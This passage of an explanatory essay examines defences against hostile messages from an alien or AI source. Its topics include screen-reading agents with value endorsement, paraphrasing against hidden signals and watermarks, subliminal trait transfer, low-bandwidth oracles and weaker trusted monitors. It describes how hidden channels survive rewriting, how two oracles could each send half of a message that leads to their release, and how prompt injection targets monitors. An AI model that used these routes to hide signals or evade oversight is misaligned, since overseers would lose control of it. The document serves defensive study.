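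The quarantined model can see the full screen and extract values from it. The privileged model knows that a value exists and what type it is, but can't read it or use it in an important action until the system has endorsed it. Suppose a user asks for "a Python package that prints colored output to the terminal", and the quarantined model finds the name termcolor in a forum post. Endorsement then works as follows.

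1. A component that has not seen the name works out what the answer should be, using only trusted sources. These may include the user's request, the privileged model's own knowledge or an official list of packages. The expectation may be one name, a short list or a pattern that the answer must fit.
2. Ordinary software compares the name from the post with this expectation. No language model judges whether they match.
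3. If they match, the system marks the name as trusted and shows it to the privileged model. Otherwise the name stays hidden.

In SA-CUA, the package name can affect only whether the comparison succeeds. An attacker can make endorsement fail, but can't get a value approved unless the expectation already allows it. It would be simpler to ask a second language model whether the name is the right package, but an attacker could choose a name such as "this-is-the-right-package", followed by an instruction, and the second model might believe it.

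The expectation also limits the source's influence. If the trusted component lists four suitable packages, the forum post can determine which of the four the system installs, but can't add a fifth. If the list contains only termcolor, the post can only confirm it. A loose pattern gives much weaker protection, because any value that fits will pass.

Commands need more checking, since one line of text can install a program or delete a file. SA-CUA breaks a command into its parts, checks that the action is one the privileged model asked for, and then checks each remaining part separately. It rejects anything it can't break down. Before starting, it also returns vague requests to the user, such as "follow the instructions on screen", because they don't describe what should happen without relying on the screen.

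### How well it works

Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected system and with CaMeL-CUA, a version of CaMeL that also operates a computer through its screen. The table gives the results with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. An attack counts as successful if it works in at least one of three runs.

| Tasks | Successful attacks on the unprotected system | Completed by the unprotected system | Completed by CaMeL-CUA | Completed by SA-CUA |
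|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 tasks that do not require reading the attacker's text | 4.8% | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
| 65 tasks with the attack mixed into useful instructions | 46.2% | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| 78 tasks in which the attacker replaces a needed value | 43.6% | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| 36 general computer tasks without an attack | – | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| 99 web tasks without an attack | – | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

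No attack succeeded against SA-CUA or CaMeL-CUA, here or with a second planner. They differed most in the second row, where SA-CUA completed 86.2% of tasks and CaMeL-CUA completed 18.5%. SA-CUA did much worse on ordinary web tasks, partly because many of them require acting on information that nobody can check independently. It also used several times as much computation as the unprotected system.

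The guarantee depends on the trusted sources being trustworthy. Seip and colleagues treated the software site GitHub as a trusted reference, even though outsiders can write there, because some tasks were impossible without it. SA-CUA also uncovers short items such as prices and ratings, which the researchers consider too limited to contain an instruction. But by their own argument about a single bit, a false rating could still influence a decision.

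### Applying this to an alien signal

Some of the cancer message could pass through such a system. Before anyone decoded the opening pages, chemists could write down the known masses of the elements, and software could compare them with the numbers in the message. The chemists would learn nothing new about the elements from a match, but it would help confirm that they had decoded the numbers correctly. If the message gave the length of a year on the sender's planet, astronomers who had not seen the figure could try to measure it with a telescope. They would learn something new, though the source would have chosen what they learned.

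Software could check only part of the recipe. It could break the recipe into steps, as SA-CUA does with commands, and check that each step used a catalogued chemical and a permitted laboratory procedure. This would keep out unknown materials and forbidden equipment, but familiar ingredients can still combine into a poison. Nobody can predict, independently of the message, what the finished molecule will do in a patient, and if somebody could, the message would be much less valuable. Seip and colleagues face the same difficulty with a request to buy a laptop that meets some condition, when the seller's description is the only evidence of whether it does.

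The long letter could not pass, because SA-CUA's endorsement does not accept free text. The quarantined model could answer narrow questions about the letter, but those answers would also need endorsement before the system acted on them. Endorsement therefore works best for things that readers already know or can find out for themselves, but much of the message's value is in things they don't know and can't find out on their own.

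People also remain exposed to the message's influence. SA-CUA restricts only what the system does, so the system can show unendorsed information to its user. A scientist could ask to see the letter and be persuaded by it without the letter affecting the privileged model.

If the source is an AI system, the privileged model must be a different system that does not share the source's aims. It can be less capable, because the comparison needs no intelligence. But if it learned the relevant facts from the source's earlier answers, its expectations would not be independent, and the source could get a falsehood approved by repeating it.

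### When the isolation is not real

All these designs also depend on people connecting the machines correctly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that a configuration mistake left some tests connected to the internet when Anthropic staff believed they were isolated. As a result, the AI models being tested reached real outside systems.

A data diode reduces this risk because, as NCSC notes, a wrong setting can't make it carry data in both directions. But it controls only the cable it is attached to. Story and den Besten's two test computers were also connected to each other by an ordinary cable and to the campus network, so that the researchers could automate the experiments. This was reasonable for measuring lost data, but in a laboratory holding a hostile message, either connection would have given the payload a way around the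 diode.

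## Does rewriting a message remove what is hidden in it?

The long letter in the cancer message cannot pass through SA-CUA's endorsement, but a trusted party could paraphrase it before anyone else reads it. If a payload depends on the source's exact wording, paraphrasing should break it. Carrigan similarly hoped that "denaturing" a signal would stop it from acting. Whether paraphrasing works depends on where in the message the payload is.

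### Three places for a payload

Suppose the recipe for the molecule includes the step "Heat the mixture to 80 °C for ten minutes, then stir until clear."

The payload may be in the message's exact symbols. For example, a file might contain a malformed character that takes over the software displaying it. If a person reads one of the file's instructions on an expendable computer and types "Warm it at 80 °C for ten minutes and stir until clear" into a new file on another machine, the new file won't contain the malformed character. Converting the original file to a simpler format has the same effect.

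The payload may also be in the choice between equivalent phrasings, such as "heat" or "warm", and "ten minutes" or "10 min". A chemist would do the same thing either way, but someone who knew what to look for could read information from the choices. Each free choice between two equally likely options can carry one bit, so a long letter can carry many. The paraphrase above replaced "heat" with "warm" but kept "ten minutes" and the order of the steps, so it removed only part of whatever the source's choices carried.

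Finally, the payload may be in the message's meaning. Suppose the message is a recipe for a mixture that produces a poison at 80 °C. A faithful paraphrase has to keep that temperature, so anyone who follows it will still make the poison. A rewriter who changed 80 to 60 would be changing what the recipe says, and would first have to know that the step was harmful.

Dangerous facts, designs and arguments work mainly through their meaning. In the persuasion experiments, the number of factual claims largely accounted for how far people changed their minds, and a faithful paraphrase repeats every claim. The paraphrase could leave out the letter's pleas to hurry, but it might still be almost as persuasive.

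### Wardens who inspect and wardens who alter

Gustavus Simmons, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, introduced the standard version of this problem in 1983 and published it as *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984). Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads all their letters and will stop the correspondence if he finds a code. Simmons later wrote in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that, under reasonable conditions, even detecting a hidden channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher behind it. Other cryptographers then proved, under a standard assumption, that prisoners can hide content in letters so that no warden with realistic computing power can tell them from ordinary ones. A passive warden, who only inspects letters, can therefore miss hidden content however carefully he reads.

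An active warden also changes the letters. During the Second World War, American postal censors deleted the X's that lovers wrote as kisses, moved the hands of watches in shipments, and reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The choice of word had apparently been a signal, and the censor disrupted it without knowing it existed.

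Altering a message has a big advantage over searching it, because the warden doesn't have to find anything hidden. He only has to change every detail that doesn't matter. But he has to leave the important details alone, and researchers have shown that prisoners can exploit this by putting part of their communication in plainly visible content.

The prisoners have agreed on a code, or at least both want to communicate. Information hidden in a message's phrasing has no effect unless someone or something responds to it. An alien civilisation probably has no accomplice on Earth, so it would gain little by hiding information this way. But an AI system's answers may reach other copies of the system, or developers may use them to train new models.

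### Removing marks from AI text

Researchers can use watermarks to measure how much hidden information survives a rewrite. A watermark is a slight statistical pattern that developers build into a model's choice of words. Readers don't notice it, but someone with the right key can detect it and conclude that the model wrote the text. The pattern is harmless, but a harmful signal could be hidden in word choice in the same way.

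*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, anyone can remove any watermark from a text without lowering its quality. The remover makes a small random change, such as replacing a few words, and undoes it if the text is now worse than the original. After enough repetitions, the text depends so little on its starting point that a detector flags it no more often than text that never had the watermark. The remover doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the watermark, and can be less capable than the model that wrote the text.

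The first assumption is that the remover can judge quality reliably. The second is that small changes preserve quality often enough, and lead far enough, for repeated changes to reach the whole range of good answers. Zhang and colleagues tried the method on three text watermarks. Average detection scores fell below the usual threshold, and GPT-4, acting as judge, only slightly preferred the originals.

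The theorem is much less helpful to someone who wants to read the message, because the rewriting it describes preserves quality but not meaning. That is enough for a student who wants to hide the origin of an essay and can accept any other essay that would get the same grade. But a laboratory can't swap a recipe for another that looks equally good, because the new one might be for a different molecule. Zhang and colleagues also note that if a question has only one good answer in one fixed format, the answer has no room for a watermark, so there is nothing to remove.

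Two years later, *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions and found that neither held well in practice. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% on a measure of agreement with human reviewers. The edited texts also stayed recognizably close to their originals. In 4,555 tests, most after a hundred or more rounds of editing, language models could always tell which of two starting texts an edited text came from. On average, the editing removed the watermark in 26% of attempts. Human reviewers judged about 60% of a sample of these successes to be worse than the originals, which reduced the estimated success rate to about 10%.

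Ordinary paraphrasing is closer to what a cautious reader would do, and the results from 2026 are mixed. In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrasing substantially weakened every watermark they tested. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), after a model from a different family paraphrased each text once, the detector caught only 35% of marked texts from one model and 57% from another. An automatic comparison suggested that the paraphrases stayed close to the original meaning.

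Other marks survived much better. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports how well three kinds of watermark could be detected after three rounds of paraphrasing. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen marked text above an unmarked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Treatment | Detection scores for the three watermarks |
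|---|---|
| None | 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Three paraphrases in a row | 0.85, 0.87, 0.80 |
| Translation into French and back | 0.93, 0.98, 0.98 |
| Summary, then expansion to full length | 0.76, 0.89, 0.60 |

A mark that scores only 0.80 can still be detectable in a long message, because weak traces add up. If the detector's outputs follow a bell curve and the passages are independent, averaging the outputs over ten passages that each score 0.80 gives a combined score above 0.99. A billion-bit message could contain thousands of such passages.

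Designers are also trying to make marks harder to remove. *AliMark* (2026), for example, puts its mark in whole sentences instead of single words so that it can better survive paraphrasing. A source that expected its messages to be paraphrased could do the same with a harmful signal. Paraphrasing is a reasonable way to weaken hidden signals, but a reader can't assume that one rewrite, or even three, has removed them.

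### Traits that pass through filtered data

In 2025, Alex Cloud, a research fellow at Anthropic, and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that seem unrelated to those preferences. They called this subliminal learning. Their best-known experiment had four steps.

1. The researchers told one copy of a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers.
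2. They discarded any answer that contained more than properly formatted numbers.
3. They trained another copy of the model, the student, on the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction about owls.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than it had before training. Harmful traits can also transfer. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes students that gave more unethical and dangerous answers after training on numbers from a teacher that behaved badly, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filtering had missed some meaningful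 references. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which trait they came from.

The explanation depends on the student and teacher having been the same model before the experiment. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Cloud and colleagues proved that a small enough training step on anything the teacher wrote moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. Training the student to continue lists of numbers as the teacher does can therefore also make it respond more like the teacher when asked about owls.

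A model that imitates another model's numbers usually doesn't pick up its preferences if the two had different starting points, because their weights are organised differently. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced most of the transfer of preferences to a single shift in the model's internal activity. The instruction to love an animal produced the shift in the teacher, and the student learned a very similar one. The same kind of shift affected a different model's choice of numbers differently, so the teacher's numbers carried little usable information about the shift for that model.

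The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common way to save computing power, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the short description of the assistant that precedes each conversation. One student named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in about 50% if the description was the same as in training, but in only 13% if the researchers left it out. However, Egan and colleagues produced subliminal learning in seven new tasks, so it isn't limited to lists of numbers.

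Three groups tested some form of paraphrasing against hidden traits, but they differed in who did the rewriting and which text was rewritten. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, reworded the questions in the training data and left the teacher's answers unchanged. Students still acquired the trait in many cases. The result is weak evidence about paraphrasing as a safeguard, because the students were still trained on the teacher's exact words.

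Gisler and colleagues had the teacher model do the paraphrasing. They told it to love dolphins, asked it to restate unrelated sentences, and used a second model to discard any restatement that changed the meaning. Students trained on the results chose dolphins 19 points more often than students trained on paraphrases from a model without the instruction. The increase was 11 points for eagles and under four for three other animals. When the original sentences were insulting to dolphins, the increase was still 18 points. A model that paraphrases faithfully can therefore still pass on a trait through its choice of words, which is a good reason not to let an AI system, or a copy of it, paraphrase the system's answers.

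The closest test of this safeguard is *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), in which an independent model paraphrased every answer in the training data. A leaning hidden in the data was often weaker but still present afterwards, even when the teacher and student models came from different families. A faithful rewrite preserves what a text mentions and how it frames its subject, which may be enough to carry a leaning.

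Developers may do better by changing the training instead of the text. Yanagisawa and colleagues penalised the student for moving away from its original behaviour early in training. On mathematics problems, this cut the average increase in the trait from 3.3 points to 0.9 and kept nearly all the improvement in mathematics. Egan and colleagues trained the same model separately on several kinds of data from one teacher and looked for a change that appeared every time. They recovered the hidden animal preferences without being told what to look for. These methods may become more important if training relies less on text written by the teacher. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in one setting, a trait could pass through the scores a judge gave to a student's answers, where there is no teacher-written text to paraphrase.

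Subliminal learning is a danger to developers who train models on a source's answers, not to people who only read them. An alien message is unlikely to cause it, even if researchers train a model on the message, because the alien source and the model would not share a starting point. There is also less evidence that subliminal learning passes on harmful traits than that it passes on a preference for a particular animal. Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to transmit general bad behaviour between fairly small models and couldn't do so reliably.

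### What rewriting costs

A paraphraser has to read the original message, so a language model doing this job is exposed to any prompt injection in it. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) tells its paraphrasing model not to follow instructions in the text, but to paraphrase them with the rest. This is sensible, but the model may still follow them. The rewriter should therefore have no tools and no access to other machines, like the quarantined model in the previous section.

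A successful attack on the rewriter would let the source decide what the paraphrase says. Other readers might then be worse off than with the original, because they would trust the paraphrase more. A human rewriter can't fall for a prompt injection but can be persuaded, and may then repeat the source's argument because they believe it. Comparing the versions of two rewriters working separately would reveal some of these failures, but not those where the same passage misled both.

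The rewriter may also damage the message by accident. To a chemist, a "clear" liquid is one you can see through, even if it is bright blue. A rewriter who thought the word meant "colourless" might tell the laboratory to stir until the colour disappeared, which might never happen. Judging whether two phrasings are equivalent takes knowledge of the subject, and the source has more of it than the rewriter. The rewriter could copy every unfamiliar phrase exactly, but then the source's wording would survive in the passages the rewriter is least able to judge.

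Measurements leave a rewriter even less freedom. The number 4.183 can't be paraphrased, although a rewriter could round it to 4.18 if the laboratory didn't need the last digit. Rounding would remove anything hidden in that digit, just as moving the hands of a watch removed any message in the time they showed. But someone has to know how much precision the cure requires before the number can be rounded safely.

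Readers may not notice such damage. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that even their best automatic judge was often wrong about whether an edit had made a text worse. If the message describes a new cancer treatment, readers might not be able to tell a mistake in the paraphrase from a fault in the source's recipe.

### Can anyone paraphrase an undeciphered message?

A paraphrase keeps a message's meaning and changes the rest, so the rewriter has to be able to tell the two apart. Luan and colleagues point out that even for ordinary language, there is no agreed formal definition of a change that preserves meaning. A rewriter cannot paraphrase a signal that nobody has deciphered, because its meaning is unknown.

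People could still transform the signal mechanically. Printing its bits as black and white dots, for instance, would defeat an attack on a particular file format. But a reversible transformation preserves everything the source encoded, and an irreversible one may destroy something essential. In compressed data, for example, changing a single bit can garble much of what follows.

People can paraphrase only the parts of the message they have deciphered, and they have to study the original to decipher it. Once chemists understood the table of elements in the opening pages, they could rewrite it in their own symbols and pass on only that version. This would protect later readers from anything hidden in the original symbols, but not the chemists or their computers. People could not paraphrase a program that they could run but not understand.

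The letter would need translating into a human language before most people could read it. The translators would choose the words, so little of the source's phrasing would remain. But a good translation would still contain the source's argument for making the drug immediately.

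## Does limiting the length of the answer protect the reader?

Paraphrasing and translation both keep the source's argument, but readers can avoid it altogether by asking for a choice from a list instead of a letter. For example, if they list twelve known drugs and let the source name only the one to try first, the source has no room to plead or explain. This limit is far tighter than the limits on length and speed in the persuasion experiments.

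### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed such a limit alongside their counterfactual oracle. They again assume that some message would get people to release the oracle. The operators prevent it from sending that message by letting it choose only from a list of answers they have judged safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) classes a yes-or-no limit as capability control, which restricts what a system can do without changing its aims.

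For more general answers, the operators can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Nobody knows this length. Hippke and Learned imagined a threat to make the sun go supernova tomorrow. It takes 43 characters, or 344 bits in a common text encoding, so the limit should be well below that.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also require the oracle to maximize only the reward for its current answer. An oracle that maximized its total reward over a hundred questions could give a hundred individually harmless answers that together lead to its release. With only the current answer's reward at stake, it gains nothing by preparing for later ones.

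The list and the reward together define the question. Suppose the operators list 11 companies and want to know whose shares will do best next week. With *n* companies on the list, they can set the reward at (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1), where *r* is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. The reward is then 1 for naming the best company, 0.5 for the sixth best and 0 for the worst. A choice of research project to fund is harder to score, because nobody can tell how good it was without a comparison. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random and rewarding the oracle for how much better its own choice does. They allow the judges to use their own impressions, although an oracle could then do well by picking projects that merely look good.

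The counterfactual oracle is safe only if it acts to get its reward. The list of allowed answers restricts any source, even a hostile one, because the source can't send an answer that isn't on it. With the list, the reward affects only how good the answers are.

### Two safe answers can make a dangerous one

Suppose the operators trust messages of up to five bits, which allow 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and needs ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the rest. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if the operators can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle could send half of a dangerous message, expecting the other to complete it. Once people read the whole message and released the oracles, both would get more reward than they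 would have for an honest answer.

Checking each list separately would not reveal dangerous combinations. A doctor might approve a list of 32 painkillers and a list of 32 blood-pressure drugs, with every drug safe by itself. But the two lists allow 1,024 pairs, and some of those pairs may be dangerous.

### How much harm a few bits can do

A short calculation limits the harm from any source. Suppose the source can send *k* bits, so it has 2<sup>k</sup> possible answers, and the reader has fixed the question and the response to each answer beforehand. Now imagine that someone secretly replaces the source's answer with one drawn at random, each being equally likely. Let *p* be the chance that harm follows. If *h*(*a*) is the chance of harm after answer *a*, then *p* is the average of *h*(*a*) over all the answers:

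*p* = [sum of all *h*(*a*)] / 2<sup>k</sup>.

The chances therefore add up to 2<sup>k</sup> × *p*. None of them is negative, so none can exceed the total, and the worst answer leads to harm with probability at most 2<sup>k</sup> × *p*.

The limit holds even if a source that knows more than the reader chooses different answers in different circumstances. The chance that at least one answer on the list would do harm in the actual circumstances is at most the sum of the chances for the separate answers, which is again 2<sup>k</sup> × *p*.

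The table shows the limit when a random answer would do harm one time in a million.

| Length of answer | Possible answers | Greatest chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 0.0002% |
| 5 bits | 32 | 0.003% |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 15 bits | 32,768 | 3.3% |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | No guarantee |

At 20 bits, the formula gives more than 100%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a similar situation to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will almost certainly get a good one, but a hostile source that can choose any apple will choose the rotten one.

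The hard part is finding *p*, which has to describe a reader who believes the answer came from the source. A laboratory would ignore "compound 7" if it knew a dice roll had produced the answer, but might spend its whole budget on the compound if it thought a superhuman system had chosen it. With a short list, the reader can do better than estimate an average, because a committee can go through 32 answers in advance and ask what would happen if it acted on each. With 20 bits, even at half a minute per answer, which is hardly enough to judge a drug, this would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

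The reader must also count everything the source can vary. If the source can reply at any second within an hour, the timing adds almost 12 bits to a five-bit answer and raises the limit in the example from 0.003% to about 11.5%. The operators can prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

### Repeated answers

Statisticians know a milder form of this problem, in which nobody is hostile. An analyst tests an idea on some data, then uses the result to choose the next test on the same data. After enough rounds, the analyst may find a pattern that exists only in that data set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) observe in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that if the earlier results fit into *k* bits, they can lead the analyst to at most 2<sup>k</sup> different next tests. If each of these tests would mislead with probability at most *β* on fresh data,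 the one the analyst runs misleads with probability at most 2<sup>k</sup> × *β*.

The protection depends on the total length of everything the analyst has seen. Similarly, four five-bit answers from a source total 20 bits, so the guarantee in the table no longer holds if the reader lets all four influence one decision. The reader's second question may also depend on the first answer, which gives the source some influence over what it is asked.

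An answer that the reader can check before going on adds little to the total, because the source can't get a false one accepted. The reader can also use fewer bits by limiting in advance how many answers can differ from the expected one. One of Dwork and colleagues' methods relies on the fact that a record with few unexpected answers has a short description. Suppose a laboratory asks about 100 drugs, expects "no" each time, and stops after the second "yes". Without this rule, the answers could form about 10<sup>30</sup> different sequences, but with it only 5,051 are possible. If a sequence picked at random from these would do harm one time in a million, the worst sequence would do harm at most 5,051 times as often, or about 0.5% of the time.

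An operator with many users needs to count the total number of bits sent to all of them. A thousand users who receive five bits each receive 5,000 bits in total, enough for about a hundred words of plain text. If the users publish their answers side by side, a source that planned for this could use the combined answers to send them all a single message.

### Harm that fits in one bit

Suppose the molecule in the cancer message is equally likely to be a cure or a poison, and a government asks an oracle whether to give it to every patient immediately. A wrong "yes" would poison the patients, and a wrong "no" would leave people to die whom the molecule could have cured. A random answer would be wrong half the time, so *p* is 50%, and 2 × 50% is 100%. The limit therefore guarantees nothing, even though the answer could not be shorter. Seip and colleagues' warning that one bit can steer an automated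 system applies to governments too.

The government can reduce the danger by asking about a smaller step, such as whether to test the molecule on cells. Then a wrong "yes" wastes some laboratory time. A wrong "no" could still lead to deaths if it ended the research, so the government should also decide beforehand that a "no" only delays the test.

A short forecast can be self-fulfilling as easily as a long one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on whether anyone hears it, such as which compound binds most tightly to a protein. They also accept questions that are "top answer preserving". To test for this, they add a blank answer to the list of possible answers. The answer that would score best if the oracle gave the blank one must still score best when the oracle gives that answer instead.

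For example, suppose an oracle earns its full reward for naming the company whose shares rise most in a week. Without a forecast, company A's shares would rise by 12%, B's by 10% and every other company's by less than 5%. If being named adds one percentage point, B would reach only 11%, so the only correct answer is A, which would have won without a forecast. If being named adds five points, B would reach 15% and overtake A. The oracle could then name either company and be right, so it would be deciding the result instead of predicting it. Questions of the first kind keep an oracle honest only if it is trying to earn the reward, because a hostile oracle could still name B and give up the reward.

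Even if a short answer is true, it may help the wrong people. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes two rivals searching for a treasure that is equally likely to be in either of two places. Each searches one place, and they split the treasure if both find it. Without advice, each gets half the treasure on average. If an AI system tells only one of them where the treasure is, that person's average rises to three quarters. If the system announces the place publicly, both go there and each gets half again, so the true, one-bit answer gives no benefit to the person it was meant to help.

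### What a few bits are worth

Short answers are most valuable when the reader already has a good list and testing each item is slow or expensive. Suppose one of ten compounds works against a cancer, and each trial takes a year. Testing them in random order takes 5.5 trials on average. An honest source that names the right compound, which takes less than four bits, reduces this to one trial. A hostile source that names a useless compound raises it to six. Following the source's advice is worthwhile as long as it is right more than one time in ten. This threshold is much lower than the 75% chance of honesty that the ideal reader needed before making the molecule, because the worst answer here adds only half a trial on average, provided that all ten compounds are safe to test.

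The formula that limits harm also limits benefit. If a random answer would succeed with probability *s*, the best *k*-bit answer succeeds with probability at most 2<sup>k</sup> × *s*. Readers should therefore look for lists of options on which success is much more common than harm. If each of 32 compounds independently has a 2% chance of working, there is about a 48% chance that at least one works, and a five-bit answer can identify it. If a random choice has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, a hostile source can raise that chance to at most about 0.003%.

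A source therefore can't deliver a new design or a long proof in a few bits. Carrigan estimated the effective information content of the human genome at 0.05 gigabytes, according to Centauri Dreams. Sending that much would take 80 million five-bit answers, and the reader would have abandoned the limit long before the last one. A proof of a few pages has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a reader who doesn't know how the proof goes can't include it among the 32 candidates that a five-bit answer can choose between.

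However, the items on the list can be as long as the reader likes. If trusted chemists write 32 complete designs of a hundred pages each, the source still needs only five bits to choose one. The source wrote none of the text, so it can't hide anything there, but it can pick a design with a mistake that the chemists missed.

With a longer list, the reader can weaken the source's influence over the choice. Suppose the chemists produce 1,000 designs and the source marks the 100 it considers best. Software then picks one of the marked designs at random and deletes the marks before anyone sees them. If a hostile source marked every harmful design, harm would be ten times as likely as with a random choice from the whole list. If the source could name a single design, it could make harm a thousand times as likely. *Embedded Agency* discusses this kind of choice, called quantilization, and points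 out two difficulties. Someone must supply a trustworthy list, and choosing from a smaller top fraction may seem to keep improving the results until the method suddenly fails.

### Showing each person a small piece

Sometimes people have to evaluate a long text that a more capable system wrote. In *Universality and security amplification*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed limiting how much each person sees instead of how much the source sends. A clever argument might persuade a careful reviewer to sabotage the work, and adding more reviewers wouldn't help if they all found it convincing. Christiano would break the text into pieces too small to hold such an argument and show each reviewer only one. A reviewer might have to find out when an event happened without learning why anybody wants to know. The date could help decide whether the event caused the Great Depression or resulted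 from the Spanish flu.

If one person reads a thousand five-bit pieces, they have received 5,000 bits, and the limit on harm is useless. If a thousand people read one piece each and don't compare them, the chance that a piece corrupts at least one of them is at most a thousand times the limit for a single piece, or about 3% in the earlier example.

Christiano also tried to estimate how small a piece must be to be safe. He suggested having people generate random questions and checking whether any made a reviewer behave badly. One person writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 a year, and he thought a team that concentrated on likely attacks could cover the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10<sup>8</sup> random questions (about 27 bits) would not include an attack and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10<sup>30</sup> (about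 100 bits), but he did not know where between them attacks would begin. Two words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 give 10<sup>8</sup> combinations, and eight words, the length of the supernova threat, give 10<sup>32</sup>. Christiano offered his figures as intuitions, but they suggest that even a single sentence may be too long.

Splitting work into small pieces makes some of it much worse. A translator who never sees a whole sentence will translate it badly, and Christiano expected that if the pieces kept shrinking, the group might forget French and be able to suggest only that someone consult a dictionary. He left open whether enough people working this way could still solve hard problems.

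Giving reviewers small pieces of a message protects them from persuasion much better than it protects the group from false information. With the cancer letter, one chemist could check whether the weights in a single step add up without reading the plea to hurry. But a false claim such as "the safe dose is 50 milligrams" also fits into a very small piece, and a reviewer could pass it on without doing anything wrong.

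### Limiting an alien message

Interstellar distance does little to limit the length of a message. Leech, who dismissed the rest of Carrigan's scenario, accepted his estimate that a link could carry 100,000 bits a second. At that rate, a gigabyte would arrive in about 22 hours. Turchin, in *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, guesses that a program able to improve itself without limit might need only hundreds of kilobytes. At Carrigan's rate, 300 kilobytes would take 24 seconds to arrive. Even at 100 bits a second, they would take less than seven hours.

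The reader therefore has to impose the limit, but can't do it just by keeping the first 20 bits of an alien message. Five bits from an AI system can identify a drug because the reader has already written the question and the list of possible drugs in a language both sides know. An alien source has to teach its language first, so the opening bits of its message mean nothing by themselves. It also chose its subject before anyone on Earth could ask a question.

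A small team could instead study the whole message in isolation and tell the outside world only which of twelve known drugs, if any, the message recommends. This answer would need less than four bits. The limit would protect everyone outside, but the team would still have read the message, which might not mention any of the twelve drugs.

If the message contained an AI and people chose to run it, they could ask it their own questions. The group that Hippke and Learned imagine running it on the Moon could replace the AI's text channel with a panel of twelve lamps, one for each permitted answer. The AI could no longer tell a guard that it knew how to save his daughter, or describe its pain to the staff. But once the AI had picked several drugs correctly, the group would want to know why they worked, and would have to restore the text channel to get an explanation.

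## Can a weaker but trusted reader screen the message?

People who want an explanation from the source have to let it send more than a few bits. But they can first run the text past a trusted monitor, a weaker system that they believe won't work against them.

### What a monitor does

For the cancer message, the monitor might be an older language model that the laboratory has used for years. It reads the message and estimates how likely it is to cause harm. That estimate determines whether the message is passed on, blocked, or referred to a person. If the source is an AI system, the monitor may also see the notes the system wrote while working out its answer. A hostile message could contain a prompt injection aimed at the monitor, so the monitor should have no tools and return only a score.

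A weaker system can be easier to trust because people know the right answers to most of the questions it can handle, so they can check more of its work. It is also less likely to be able to plan a long deception or recognise a test. But weakness alone doesn't make a system trustworthy. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) say that AI developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and call for outside evaluators to test separately whether the monitors cover every use of the system, would detect serious misbehaviour, and can be trusted. A monitor closely related to the source might share its aims and so fail the last test.

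Screening works best when harm is easier to recognise than to produce. A monitor doesn't need to know chemistry to notice that a message urges a laboratory to skip a safety trial. But recognising that a new molecule is a slow poison may take as much knowledge of chemistry as designing it, and in that case a weaker monitor is little help.

### When harm is rare

Suppose an AI system gives a million answers, ten of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful answers but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag nine harmful answers and about 10,000 harmless ones, and miss one harmful answer. Only about one flagged answer in 1,100 is harmful. A person who spent ten minutes on each flagged answer would need almost 1,700 hours to check them all, and might stop looking carefully after hundreds of false alarms in a row.

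A single long message causes the same problem. A billion bits of plain text is roughly a million sentences, so a monitor that scored each sentence separately would raise a similar number of false alarms. It would also miss any harm that depended on several sentences together.

Adding a second monitor with the same error rates can reduce false alarms or missed harm, but not both. The table gives the average results if the two monitors err independently.

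| Rule for flagging an answer | Harmful answers caught, out of 10 | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor objects | 9 | 10,000 |
| Both monitors object | 8.1 | 100 |
| Either monitor objects | 9.9 | 19,900 |

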